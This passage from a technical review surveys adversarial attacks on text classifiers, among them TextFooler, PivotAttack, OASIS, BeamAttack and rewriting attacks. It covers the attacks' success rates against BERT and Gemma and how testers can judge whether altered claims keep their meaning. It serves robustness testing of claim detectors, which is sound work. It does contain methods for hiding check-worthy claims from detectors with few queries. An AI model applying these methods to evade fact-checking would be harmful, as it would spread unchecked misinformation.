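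Outsiders can reduce their queries in other ways. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) explores how to find the influential words with fewer queries when the attacker sees only scores. An attacker can also test substitutions on a copy of the model, although TextFooler's altered texts transferred poorly between different model designs. Of the long film reviews that Jin and colleagues altered to fool BERT, only about 15% also fooled either of two older kinds of network. A copy trained on ClaimBuster's published code and data would resemble the service far more closely, so a tester should measure transfer from such a copy instead of relying on the 15% figure.

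### Attacks that see only the label

Because label-only attacks have no scores to rank the words by, many start by replacing a large number of words at once until the label flips. They then restore as many of the original words as they can without flipping it back.

In the toy example, such an attack might start with "The mayor trimmed financing for the town's libraries", which the detector labels "not check-worthy". Restoring "city's" doesn't change the label, so the attacker keeps the original word. Restoring "funding" raises the score to 0.52, and restoring "cut" raises it to 0.74. The attacker can't see these scores but sees the label return to "check-worthy" each time, and so keeps "financing" and "trimmed". The result is the same sentence that TextFooler found.

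Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, criticise this approach because it starts far from the original text and spends many queries on the way back. Their attack starts from the original and looks for a pivot set, a small group of words that holds the label in place. For a candidate set $S$, the program creates random variants $z$ of the text $x$ that keep every word in $S$ and disturb the others. It then estimates how often the model $f$ gives the same label as before:

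$$p_S = \Pr\big[f(z) = f(x)\big]$$

Each query returns only a label, but the program can test many variants and use the share whose label stays the same in place of the missing score. In the review fragment "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" wasn't enough to hold the label steady, but keeping both "great" and "character" was. PivotAttack then replaces the words in the pivot set with neighbours from counter-fitted vectors. To limit the number of queries, it uses a multi-armed bandit method, which divides a small number of trials among options whose value is uncertain.

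With 100 queries per text, PivotAttack flipped 47.5% of BERT's correct answers on short film reviews, against 41.3% for the next best attack. On two sets of longer reviews, however, an earlier attack called HyGloadAttack equalled or beat it against BERT. The pivot sets also contribute less to the success than the paper suggests. When Liang and colleagues chose the pivot words at random in a test on an older network, the success rate on short film reviews fell only from 50.6% to 46%.

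Newer models were also vulnerable. PivotAttack succeeded on 32.1% of short film reviews against a small version of the language model Qwen2.5 that the researchers had trained for the task, and on 62.2% against Gemma 3, which had no such training. Replacing BERT with a small language model may therefore not solve the problem.

Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, combined existing label-only attacks. They used BERT and 100 film reviews to search for a good sequence of three attacks, then applied it unchanged to other models and other kinds of text. Each attack in the sequence starts again from the original text and can use whatever remains of a shared budget of 1,000 queries. In every test they report, the combination had a higher success rate than the nine attacks they compared it with, though sometimes by less than a percentage point. Against the trained Qwen2.5 model on film-review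 sentences, its success rate was 42.0%, compared with 41.6% for the next best attack.

Chaining the three strongest attacks flipped 49.5% of the trained model's correct answers on questions from Yahoo, compared with 56.5% for the OASIS sequence. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to strong attacks tending to succeed on the same texts. A tester can use this finding without running OASIS by choosing attacks that search in different ways and counting a sentence as vulnerable if any of them succeeds.

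The OASIS and PivotAttack papers describe the strongest recent label-only attacks, but they don't settle which is stronger. They use different query budgets, and the OASIS experiments leave out PivotAttack. Independent tests would help, because the papers' author lists overlap and all the figures come from the attacks' own developers. PivotAttack is the more natural choice for testing against someone who can only post and has 50 queries, since Liang and colleagues tested it at budgets that low. For a user with a key and access to scores, beam search on a reviewed synonym list is a more relevant test than either attack.

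### Why one synonym works and another does not

In the toy example, replacing "cut" with "trimmed" lowers the score from 0.81 to 0.52, while replacing it with "reduced" lowers it only to 0.77. A reader would consider both words fair substitutes.

One reason synonym swaps can change a classifier's output is that it learns from labelled examples, not from a definition. Any word that is more common under one label helps to predict that label, even if it has little to do with why people chose it. Jin and colleagues link their results to work by Niven and Kao (2019), who found that BERT relies on statistical cues of this kind. Suppose "cut" appears in 90 sentences of a detector's training data, and people labelled 75 of them check-worthy. The word is then good evidence for a high score. If "trimmed" appears in only two sentences, there is little evidence for scoring it the same way.

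A synonym's rarity may also matter in itself. Training adjusts a word's vector in response to the texts that contain it, and the 23,000 or so debate sentences used to train the detector will contain few examples of unusual synonyms. Most of these synonyms appeared in BERT's earlier, general training, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it. BERT also splits rarer words into fragments, which may not combine into anything close to the common word. The evidence for an effect of frequency is mostly indirect. *RTD-Guard* (2026) describes FGWS, a detector of adversarial texts that relies on substitutions based on word frequency. This method would make little sense if successful attacks used rare and common words equally.

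The distance between word vectors is part of the explanation too, but direction can matter as much as distance. For a small change, the gap between the model's two output numbers, $z_1 - z_0$, changes by roughly

$$\Delta(z_1 - z_0) \approx g \cdot (v' - v)$$

where $v$ is the vector of the original word, $v'$ is the vector of its replacement, and $g$ is the gradient, which gives the sensitivity of the gap to each number in the vector. Imagine vectors with two numbers instead of 768, and let $g$ be (4, −1). If moving from "cut" to "trimmed" changes the vector by (−0.30, 0.17), the gap falls by 1.37, enough to take the score from 0.81 to 0.52. If moving from "cut" to "reduced" changes it by (0.02, 0.32), the gap falls by only 0.24, and the score is 0.77. The two replacements are almost equally far from "cut", but "trimmed" lies in a direction to which the model is much more sensitive.

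A team with the weights can use the same calculation to find promising swaps quickly. When Yoo and colleagues ranked words by the size of the gradient instead of by deletion, the average number of queries on short film reviews with word vectors fell from 29 to 14, and the success rate rose slightly. The formula is an approximation. Roth and colleagues note that it assumes the model responds almost linearly and the other words stay fixed, which is probably untrue in most cases. The team should therefore use it to make a shortlist and then query the model with the actual sentences.

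The attacker usually chooses synonyms using a different set of word vectors from the target model's. Two words close together in a counter-fitted table may be far apart in the detector, because nobody adjusted the detector's vectors to keep synonyms together. A team can investigate which of these causes applies to its own model by listing the successful swaps, along with each word's frequency in the training data and the distance between the two words' vectors in the model.

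## Checking that the altered text still makes the same claim

Some word replacements change what a sentence says, so the test program can record a success when the detector has made no error. Suppose an attack turns "The mayor cut funding for the city's libraries" into "The mayor discussed funding for the city's libraries", and the score falls from 0.81 to 0.30. The test program records a success, but the second sentence's claim is much less worth checking, so the detector is right to score it lower.

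Attacks are likely to produce many such false successes, because they try many replacements and keep the ones that lower the score most. A replacement that changes the meaning often lowers the score correctly. *Double Perturbation* (2021) gives some evidence of this from sentiment classification. Annotators judged synonym swaps in 100 original texts and in 100 slightly different texts where the same swaps fooled the model. They found that the sentiment stayed the same in 85% of the original texts but only 71% of the others.

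### What a fair example must satisfy

For a claim detector, an altered sentence is a fair test if it meets four conditions:

- It means the same as the original.
- It has no new grammatical errors.
- A person would give it the same label as the original.
- A reader would not suspect that someone had altered it.

Morris and colleagues propose a similar list, but with a limit on the number of changed characters instead of the condition about labels. This limit matters mainly for misspellings.

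Meaning and label need separate checks because either can change without the other. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The reverse is common in film reviews, where a swap can garble the description of the plot but leave the review just as negative.

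### What people made of TextFooler's swaps

Jin and colleagues had people check 100 short film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an older network, and 100 altered examples from the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Two native English speakers completed each task. They rated the grammar of the altered reviews at 4.01 out of 5 and that of the originals at 4.22. Their labels for the original and altered versions agreed for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the other examples. They also rated each altered text as similar to its original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the other examples.

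Morris and colleagues asked more people a stricter question. They paid ten crowd workers to judge each of 100 successful examples for every combination of attack and dataset. The workers saw the original and altered text side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement on a five-point scale with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning." Morris and colleagues proposed that a valid example should average at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, and those from an earlier genetic attack averaged 2.70.

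The wording of the question probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two texts "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. In one case, TextFooler changed a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

The altered texts also had problems with grammar and naturalness. LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Workers who saw short reviews one at a time and judged whether a computer had altered them were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They spotted 57% of the altered reviews and wrongly suspected 19% of the unaltered ones.

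Jin and colleagues' finding about labels has held up better. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 people about reviews altered by nine attacks. Participants correctly labelled 88.8% of the original reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones. For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, not significantly lower than for the originals. For BAE and CLARE, which take their replacements from masked language models, it was only 55.4%, close to guessing. The paper emphasises that people mislabelled 28% of the altered reviews, but the attacks account for only about 17 points of that, because people also mislabelled 11% of the originals.

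TextFooler often changes the meaning of a review while leaving its sentiment recognisable. This is less of a problem for testing a sentiment classifier, but a fact-checker needs the claim itself to stay the same.

### How far success falls under stricter rules

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which uses TextFooler's search method but applies stricter rules at every step. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9. They also required a similarity of 0.98 between the sentence vectors of the original and altered texts, and rejected any swap that made LanguageTool report a new error. To choose the two thresholds, they asked people to rate pairs of words and pairs of passages at different levels of similarity.

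The table gives the results against BERT, including success rates when Morris and colleagues removed one rule at a time from TFAdjusted.

| | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.37 | 3.41 | 3.05 |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.18 | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Success rate, TextFooler | 86.6% | 85.0% | 93.2% |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 10.6% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
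| TFAdjusted without the word-similarity rule | 52.9% | 87.1% | 74.6% |
| TFAdjusted without the sentence-similarity rule | 28.7% | 45.0% | 22.9% |
| TFAdjusted without the grammar rule | 11.6% | 15.0% | 5.8% |

A better search would not have changed the result much. Morris and colleagues also ran a genetic search under the strict rules, and it succeeded on 12.0% of the short reviews. They conclude that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks when the altered text must keep its meaning and grammar. The strength of that conclusion depends on whether the strict rules reject the right swaps.

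### Why automatic filters let bad swaps through

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 4,140 news texts that the PWWS attack had altered to fool BERT. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, and it had replaced 26,600 words in these texts. Only about 20% of the replacements were synonyms in the sense the writer intended. Another 75% were synonyms for some other sense of the word, and about 4% were different forms of the same word. For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", which fits advice about travel but not "I highly recommend it".

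Other sources of synonyms did worse. Chiang and Lee took the 30 nearest neighbours of each attacked word in the counter-fitted vectors that TextFooler uses. On average, about one of the 30 was a WordNet synonym in any sense of the word, and only 0.22 matched the sense used in the text. When BERT predicted 30 candidates for a hidden word, an average of 0.08 were synonyms in the right sense.

These figures probably understate how many swaps a reader would accept. WordNet leaves out words that would be fine in context, and the program Chiang and Lee used to identify each word's sense can make mistakes. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people still gave the correct label to 74.8% of the texts that PWWS had altered. But even if the share of good synonyms were much higher, the filters would still have many bad ones to remove.

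Chiang and Lee tested the three filters that TFAdjusted relies on, and each had a serious weakness:

- **Word similarity** separates synonyms from opposites almost perfectly, but it is poor at separating right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones. It scored 0.63 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Other forms of the same word tend to score higher than real synonyms, so a higher minimum favours swaps like "film" to "films".
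- **Sentence similarity** hardly responds to a few changed words. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, while many attacks accept anything above 0.85 or an even lower figure. Opposites scored about as well as synonyms.
- **LanguageTool** misses many wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 such errors into each of 1,039 correct sentences, and the program reported 0.97 errors per sentence.

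TFAdjusted's 10.6% success rate on short reviews could be too high or too low. Some of its successes use ungrammatical verb forms that LanguageTool did not flag, which makes the figure too high. But the minimum word-vector similarity of 0.9 also excludes some good synonyms, which an attacker choosing words by hand could use.

### Small words that change a claim

The threat model for a claim-detection API already bars changes to names, numbers and negations. The truth of a claim can also depend on quantities such as "most" and hedges such as "may" or "about". Attack programs treat many words of all these kinds as ordinary words that can be replaced. In ten examples that Morris and colleagues picked at random, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which removes the negation. It also changed "possession" to "property" in a review of the film *Possession*, because the lower-case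 title looked like a common noun. A claim detector's test set would contain many more words of this kind. Political terms are also risky to replace. "Deficit" and "debt" are close in meaning, but a claim about one can be true when the same claim about the other is false.

Three invented pairs show what a rater has to separate.

A synonym attack might change "The governor closed twelve rural hospitals last year" to "The governor shut twelve rural hospitals last year". Both sentences are true in the same circumstances and matter equally to the public. If the detector's score drops sharply for the second sentence, the detector has made an error and the attack has succeeded.

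A synonym attack might change "Most of the city's new buses failed inspection" to "Many of the city's new buses failed inspection". If 40 of 100 buses failed, the first sentence is false and the second is arguably true. Both are check-worthy, so a low score for the second is still an error by the detector. But the attacker has replaced the original claim with a weaker one instead of hiding it, so a tester should record this case separately and leave it out of the success rate for synonym substitution.

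A synonym attack might replace "fever" with "pyrexia" in the sentence "This cough syrup causes fever in one child in ten". Pyrexia is the medical term for fever, so the claim is the same. But ClaimBuster's labels depend on whether the general public would be interested in a claim, and a student coder who doesn't recognise the word might label the claim unimportant. A doctor would probably label the two sentences alike. Whether the detector has made an error therefore depends on whose labels it is meant to reproduce, which the team has to decide before the test.

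### What a biologist rejected

In the closest study to this problem, *Analyzing Robustness of Automatic Scientific Claim Verification Tools against Adversarial Rephrasing Attacks*, Layne, Ratul and colleagues (2024) attacked VERISCI, a program that searches research abstracts and decides whether they support or refute a scientific claim. They used four general-purpose attack tools and their own, T5-ParEvo, which trains a language model on rephrasings that have already fooled the verifier.

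They checked the results in two stages. An automatic checker first required the technical terms to stay the same, apart from small changes of ending. It then required two-way entailment. A sentence $A$ entails a sentence $B$, written $A \models B$, if $B$ must be true whenever $A$ is. An altered claim passes only if

$$A \models B \quad \text{and} \quad B \models A$$

Checking in only one direction would accept the swap of "most" for "many", because if most buses failed, then many did. After the automatic stage, a molecular biologist read every successful attack and accepted those that were grammatical and kept the scientific meaning.

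| Attack | Claims that fooled VERISCI | Passed the automatic checker | Accepted by the biologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 229 | 88 | 15 |
| BERT-Attack | 219 | 34 | 15 |
| BAE | 242 | 29 | 9 |
| CheckList | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| T5-ParEvo | 155 | 155 | 73 |

BAE had the most successes of any attack, but only 9 of its 242 were valid. Layne and colleagues give several reasons why general tools fail on biomedical claims. Names of drugs, diseases and enzymes rarely have synonyms. For words such as "cell", the tools may choose substitutes that fit the everyday sense instead of the scientific one. TextFooler also tends to rank technical terms among the first words to replace. Of the TextFooler claims that the biologist rejected, 88% were rejected for scientific errors and the other 12% for grammar. In all 15 that the biologist accepted, TextFooler had replaced an ordinary word.

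The results also show the limits of the automatic checker. T5-ParEvo returns only claims that pass it, yet the biologist rejected 82 of the 155. Layne and colleagues include a doubtful case in an illustration of how the checker works. The original claim is that antimicrobial agents are less effective because of the pressure of their use, and one of the invented rephrasings that pass weakens this by saying they are "sometimes less effective".

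The counts depend on the judgment of one biologist from the research team, and another expert might have judged some cases differently. VERISCI also judges whether a claim is true rather than detecting claims, so its success rates are weak evidence of how a claim detector would perform. But the general tools would have the same difficulty with meaning if they were altering a politician's claim about the deficit.

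### When the attacker does not mind clumsy text

A malicious user may not care whether a text meets all four conditions. Morris and colleagues mention people who share illegal PDFs. The readers know that someone has altered the document to get it past a filter and don't mind as long as they can understand it. Supporters of a politician might be just as tolerant of an oddly worded post.

Dyrmishi and colleagues disagree, arguing that unnatural texts are not a relevant threat because propaganda or a phishing e-mail has to convince its reader. Their participants identified 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered and could point to about half of the changed words. However, they had read beforehand in the questionnaire that a program might have replaced some words, and half of the texts they saw in that part were altered. Someone scrolling through social media gets no such warning and sees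 plenty of bad grammar written by people.

Clumsy wording also matters less when the aim is to avoid a claim detector. If the attack works, the sentence never reaches the fact-checker's list, and only its intended audience reads it. It seems right to require the same meaning in every test, but to require correct grammar and wording that doesn't arouse suspicion only for prepared speeches, where awkward wording would embarrass the speaker. For online posts, the tester can keep the clumsy successes and report how many there were.

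Accepting bad grammar may not help the attacker much. When Morris and colleagues removed only the grammar rule, TFAdjusted's success rate on short reviews rose by one percentage point. The true effect could be larger, since LanguageTool was already missing many errors. Removing the word-similarity rule had a far greater effect, but it allowed replacements that changed the meaning.

### A procedure for checking a test

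Automatic filters are cheap enough to run on every query, while people can judge only a sample. A team can combine them as follows.

1. **Restrict the replacements before the attack.** Review the synonym sets by word sense, and block changes to names, numbers, quantities, negations, comparisons and hedges. Add the technical terms of politics and economics to the blocked list.
2. **Test the filters on known bad swaps.** Give the entailment model and the grammar checker sentences with opposites, changed quantities and wrong verb forms, and see how many they catch. Then run the filters inside the search, so that the attack can look for another replacement when they reject one.
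3. **Draw a random sample of successes.** One hundred per attack is a reasonable start. Sample hidden claims and inflated trivial remarks separately, because a swap can fail in different ways in each.
4. **Show single sentences first.** Mix altered sentences with untouched ones, and never show a rater both versions of the same sentence at this stage. Ask for a check-worthiness label under the service's own definition, a guess at whether someone altered the text, and a restatement of the claim in the rater's own words. The labels on the untouched sentences give the ordinary rate of human disagreement.
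5. **Then show the pairs.** Use the statement about preserving the original meaning, with the five-point scale, and avoid the word "similar". Add the question "Could one of these be true and the other false?"
6. **Check the raters.** Include some easy pairs with known answers and drop raters who get them wrong, a step that Morris and colleagues wished they had taken. At the six cents per answer that they paid, ten ratings for each of 100 pairs would cost $60. Have at least two fact-checkers read the same pairs, since crowd workers may miss a change that matters in a particular field.
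7. **Measure agreement.** Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two raters for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of pairs on which they agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two fact-checkers each call 80% of the pairs valid and agree on 85%. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, so kappa is 0.53, which is only moderate agreement. In the study by Morris and colleagues, ten workers judged each pair by choosing one of five answers, and on average only about five workers chose the most common answer. A team should therefore expect disagreement and report it.

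8. **Count only valid successes.** Accept an altered sentence if the average meaning rating is at least 4, most raters give it the original label, and the fact-checkers agree that it makes the same claim. Report disputed pairs separately.

In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues proposed scores for fact-checking attacks that also account for whether the altered examples are correct. This adjustment can be large. Suppose a detector correctly flags 2,000 of 2,500 check-worthy sentences and an attack hides 1,200 of them. The raw success rate is 60%, and accuracy under attack on these sentences is 32%. If raters accept 40 of 100 randomly chosen successes as valid, then about 480 of the 1,200 are valid, which gives a success rate of 24% and an accuracy under attack of 61%. With a sample of 100, the share of valid successes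 could easily be ten points higher or lower, so the adjusted success rate is roughly between 18% and 30%.

Even that range may be too low. The attack stopped searching once it found a swap, so when raters reject that swap as unfair, a longer search might still have found a fair one. The team should therefore block the rejected replacements, run the attack again, and repeat the check on a fresh sample until the raters accept most of what they see.

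## What attack tests have found on misinformation and claim classifiers

Most published attack tests in this field target classifiers that predict whether a text is credible, not whether a claim is worth checking. Credibility classifiers are still the closest comparison for a claim detector, because many of them also consist of BERT with a small final layer, they process similar political text, and some of the people whose posts they classify want to fool them.

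### How BODEGA tests a classifier

Until recently, nearly every test used its own data, models and attacks, so nobody could compare the results. To fix this, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion built BODEGA, a public benchmark described in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*. BODEGA has four tasks, each with two possible answers.

| Task | What the classifier reads | What counts as non-credible | Training texts | BERT's F1 |
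|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | A whole news article | The article comes from a source that journalists rated as hyperpartisan | 60,235 | 0.75 |
| Propaganda | One sentence from a news article | The sentence uses one of 14 propaganda techniques | 12,675 | 0.64 |
| Fact verification | A claim with sentences from Wikipedia | The Wikipedia sentences refute the claim | 172,763 | 0.94 |
| Rumours | A Twitter post and its replies | The post spreads a story without a reliable source | 8,694 | 0.75 |

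The propaganda task most resembles claim detection, because its inputs are single political sentences and 29% of them are labeled positive, the same share as in ClaimBuster's data.

Each task in BODEGA has about 400 texts for the attacker to alter. The target models are a small recurrent network (an older design, trained from scratch), BERT, and two versions of Google's language model Gemma, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The attacker sees the model's score and knows its general design and training data. BODEGA counts the attacker's queries but doesn't limit them. Of the eight attack programs tested, six change words, one changes letters, and one paraphrases whole sentences.

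In the untargeted scenario, any changed decision counts as a success, even if the model's first answer was wrong. BERT makes many mistakes on propaganda before any attack, so some of the changed decisions will be corrections, and their share isn't an attack success rate in the usual sense. In the targeted scenario, the attacker starts only from non-credible texts that the model recognised and has to get them accepted as credible, which is equivalent to hiding a check-worthy claim.

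### Scoring one altered sentence

BODEGA gives each altered text a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{BODEGA score} = \text{confusion} \times \text{meaning} \times \text{spelling}$$

Confusion is 1 if the model changed its decision and 0 if it didn't. The meaning score comes from BLEURT, a program that researchers use to compare machine-written sentences with reference sentences. The spelling score depends on the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other:

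$$\text{spelling} = 1 - \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

The toy attack turned "The mayor cut funding for the city's libraries" into "The mayor trimmed financing for the city's libraries". Changing "cut" to "trimmed" takes seven character edits, and changing "funding" to "financing" takes four. The longer sentence has 52 characters, so the spelling score is 1 − 11/52, or 0.79. If BLEURT rated the meaning at 0.80, the BODEGA score would be 1 × 0.80 × 0.79, or 0.63. The benchmark averages scores over all texts and counts failures as zero, so if the attack failed on a second sentence, its average would be about 0.32.

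The spelling factor makes sense for attacks that rely on typos or look-alike letters, but it penalises a good synonym for being long and hardly penalises a changed digit. In one fact-verification text, BERT-ATTACK changed the year of a film from 1986 to 1987. The result was among its 20 highest-scoring examples for that task against the recurrent network, even though a fact-checker would reject it at once.

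### Which attacks worked, and on which models

Averaged over the four models in the untargeted scenario, BERT-ATTACK had the best score on every task except propaganda. It changed 90% of decisions on biased news, 83% on fact verification and 62% on rumours. On propaganda, a genetic attack scored slightly higher and changed 84% of decisions, compared with 72% for BERT-ATTACK, but it needed 887 queries per sentence and BERT-ATTACK needed 76. TextFooler also changed 72%, with 62 queries. Someone with a free API key could send enough queries for any of these attacks.

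Whether larger language models are harder to fool is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, modern language models are often more vulnerable than older, smaller ones, with attacks on Gemma "up to 27% more successful" than attacks on BERT. The table gives the best attack's score in each case, so a higher number means a more vulnerable model.

| Task | BERT, targeted | Gemma 7B, targeted | BERT, untargeted | Gemma 7B, untargeted |
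|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Propaganda | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Fact verification | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Rumours | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The 27% is the relative increase in the BODEGA score on fact verification, from 0.41 to 0.52, not an increase in the share of texts that fooled the model. In the targeted scenario, the larger Gemma was easier to fool than BERT on three of the four tasks. In the untargeted scenario, it was easier to fool on only two, one of them by just 0.01. On biased news it was much harder to fool in both scenarios. The models also differed in more than size, because the researchers adapted Gemma with a training method that needs less computing power and adjusts a small set of added numbers at reduced precision.

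The results support the conclusion that a more accurate model isn't reliably more robust. Gemma 7B had a higher F1 than BERT on propaganda and fact verification, but it was easier to fool on both in the targeted scenario. A team that replaces BERT with a larger model should therefore expect to repeat the attack tests.

For each task, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion also read the 20 highest-scoring examples from BERT-ATTACK's attacks on the recurrent network. On propaganda, 10 of the 20 changes were true synonyms, such as "houses" for "homes". Nine were small errors of punctuation, typing or grammar, and one changed the meaning slightly. On fact verification, only two were synonyms, eight were typographic, and five changed the meaning substantially. These samples are favourable to the attack, because they are its highest-scoring examples against the weakest target.

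They also judge whether meaning is preserved less strictly than a fact-checker would. In an example they consider good, BERT-ATTACK replaced "Despite" with "Given" before "the hysteria of the left" in a sentence about the Trump administration's firmness towards Russia. The recurrent network had classified the sentence as propaganda with 95% confidence, and the swap changed its decision. The label probably should have stayed the same, because the loaded word "hysteria" was still there. But the administration looks firm in spite of the hysteria in the original, and seemingly because of it in the altered version.

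### The 2024 attack competition

BODEGA became the basis of InCrediblAE, the attack competition at the 2024 CheckThat! lab. Przybyła and colleagues added a fifth task, recognising tweets that support false claims about COVID-19. This task had 595 texts to attack, while the others had about 400 each. The three target models were the recurrent network, BERT, and a surprise model that the teams first saw a week before the deadline. It was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, which the organisers had adversarially trained with examples from BERT-ATTACK.

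Six teams took part. OpenFact won by combining several attacks, trying a second when the first failed. For three of the tasks it used CLARE, which also inserts and merges words. TextTrojaners came second with a beam search over words that a masked language model suggested. Both finished far ahead of the other teams and of plain BERT-ATTACK, which averaged 0.43.

People then judged 100 successful examples from each team, all from attacks on the surprise model in the fact-verification task. Their ranking was almost the reverse of the automatic one. The last column below is the share of changed decisions multiplied by the share of examples that kept their meaning, a rough estimate of how often each attack really worked on that task.

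| Team | Main method | Average BODEGA score, all tests | Decisions changed | Kept the meaning | Changed and kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Word changes, several attacks in turn | 0.75 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Word changes, beam search | 0.71 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike letters and split words | 0.49 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | Word changes from a masked model | 0.48 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
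| MMU_NLP | Look-alike letters and word changes | 0.38 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | Look-alike letters | 0.35 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

By this estimate, MMU_NLP, which had finished fifth, had the best attack, and the three teams that only changed words did worst. The organisers and contestants rated the attacks, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52), but the gap between 14% and 62% is too wide for that to explain it.

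The competition's results don't show that word substitution rarely works. The teams were competing for a BODEGA score, and the rules allowed programs to change dates and places, as OpenFact's entry often did. Such changes matter most in fact verification. A team that blocked changes to names and numbers and used a reviewed synonym list would change fewer decisions but keep the meaning far more often. The competition can't show what the net effect would be.

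The surprise model gives an early indication of how much adversarial training might help. On propaganda sentences, BERT-ATTACK changed 70% of BERT's decisions but only 32% of the surprise model's. TurQUaz's success rate fell from 68% to 26%. The rates for the two leading teams fell only slightly, from 97% to 93% for OpenFact and from 99% to 97% for TextTrojaners. But TextTrojaners' queries per sentence rose from about 4,100 to 10,300, and its average meaning score fell from 0.71 to 0.55.

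The adversarial training seems to have helped against the attack that supplied the examples and against some weaker attacks, but a strong search could still succeed by damaging the text more. On fact verification, the training gave no gain even against BERT-ATTACK, which changed 77% of BERT's decisions and 79% of the surprise model's. The competition did not include a RoBERTa model with ordinary training, so some of the improvement on propaganda may come from RoBERTa itself rather than the adversarial training.

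### BeamAttack and the words it chose

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) is a later, fuller study of the TextTrojaners team's method. The program ranks the words by importance, then uses beam search to decide which to keep, delete or swap for replacements generated by a large version of RoBERTa. Once it has found a set number of versions that change the model's decision, usually ten, it returns the one closest to the original by BLEURT score.

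BeamAttack searches very widely for word substitutions. Against BERT on propaganda sentences, it kept 60 versions at a time and considered 80 replacements for a word. It changed 98% of decisions, with a BODEGA score of 0.69. Against the adversarially trained RoBERTa, it changed 97%, but the score was only 0.45 because the altered sentences were further from the originals. Rumours were the hardest task, where it changed 80% of BERT's decisions and 87% of RoBERTa's.

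The abstract gives a success rate of over 99%, but the paper's analysis reports 6,503 successes, or 97.16% of all texts. The lower figure fits the detailed results. The human ratings matter much more than this difference, since 63% of the team's rated examples had changed the meaning and 30% made no sense.

Fazla and colleagues explain that this happens because RoBERTa suggests words that fit the sentence, whatever the original word meant, and the search then picks the suggestion that moves the target model's score most. In one case, the attack changed "stopped being together", in a claim about a band, to "stopped being pants". The program inserted "facts" in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488, probably because the target models associated those words strongly with one label.

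The beam search did not cause this problem, and it is still a good choice for a test that uses a reviewed synonym list. An unrestricted version could help a team diagnose a claim detector, because counting the inserted words would show which words the detector relies on too much. Its success rate, however, would be a poor measure of robustness. If ClaimBuster's current model still relies on numbers and past-tense verbs, as the 2017 model did, an unrestricted attack would probably start by removing the facts that made the claim worth checking.

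### Rewriting by language models

Given the original sentence, a language model can rephrase all of it, including its grammar and word order. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion tested this with their program TREPAT, under a limit of 50 queries per text. One version sends whole rewrites to the target classifier, and the other first splits them into small changes. The table gives the share of BERT's decisions that each attack changed.

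| Task | Average length in words | BERT-ATTACK | Whole rewrites | Split rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 35% | 56% | 39% |
| Fact verification | 41 | 31% | 64% | 44% |
| Rumours | 320 | 5% | 17% | 14% |
| Biased news | 709 | 0% | 30% | 19% |

BERT-ATTACK fails completely on news articles because it uses up its 50 queries identifying which words matter. When the researchers had it choose words at random instead, it changed 11% of decisions. On short texts, the advantage of rewriting is smaller than it appears. Whole rewrites of propaganda sentences averaged 0.54 for preserving meaning, compared with 0.72 for BERT-ATTACK. On the combined BODEGA score, BERT-ATTACK and the split rewrites tied at 0.23.

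Two linguists compared 350 pairs of successful examples, each with one from TREPAT and one from the best of the other attacks. On propaganda sentences, they thought TREPAT kept the meaning better in 64% of the cases where they had a preference, but the two were about equal on natural wording. These comparisons don't show whether either text makes the same claim as the original. TREPAT sometimes repeated information, and its language models tended to replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms.

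*CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) tested a rewriting attack on systems that look up evidence to decide whether a claim is true. The attack uses two language models, one to rewrite the claim and another to revise the rewriting instructions after each failure. It uses only the system's decision and makes at most 10 queries. On 500 political statements, it succeeded 46.92% of the time on average across four systems, while none of the older attacks exceeded 26.56%.

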